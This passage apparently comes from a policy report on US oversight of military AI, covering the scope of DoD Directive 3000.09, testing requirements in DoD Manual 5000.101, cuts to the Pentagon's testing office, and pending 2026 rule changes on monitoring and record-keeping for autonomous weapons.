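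The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons. Software that labels images for an analyst may therefore fall outside it, even if a strike follows. CSIS argues for extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention.

The Department of Defense's separate testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers AI-enabled military systems more broadly. It requires a monitoring plan, criteria for further testing after fielding, and timely detection of data drift. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. These requirements go further than the US rules for hospital models. But the manual leaves each program to set its own retesting criteria and does not cover generative AI.

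It is less certain that the department can carry out these checks. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, later found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The department acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods for testing AI are still emerging.

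The rules are also changing. The June 2026 White House memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also asked for standardized methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, and for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding. A Senate panel has separately approved rules that would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
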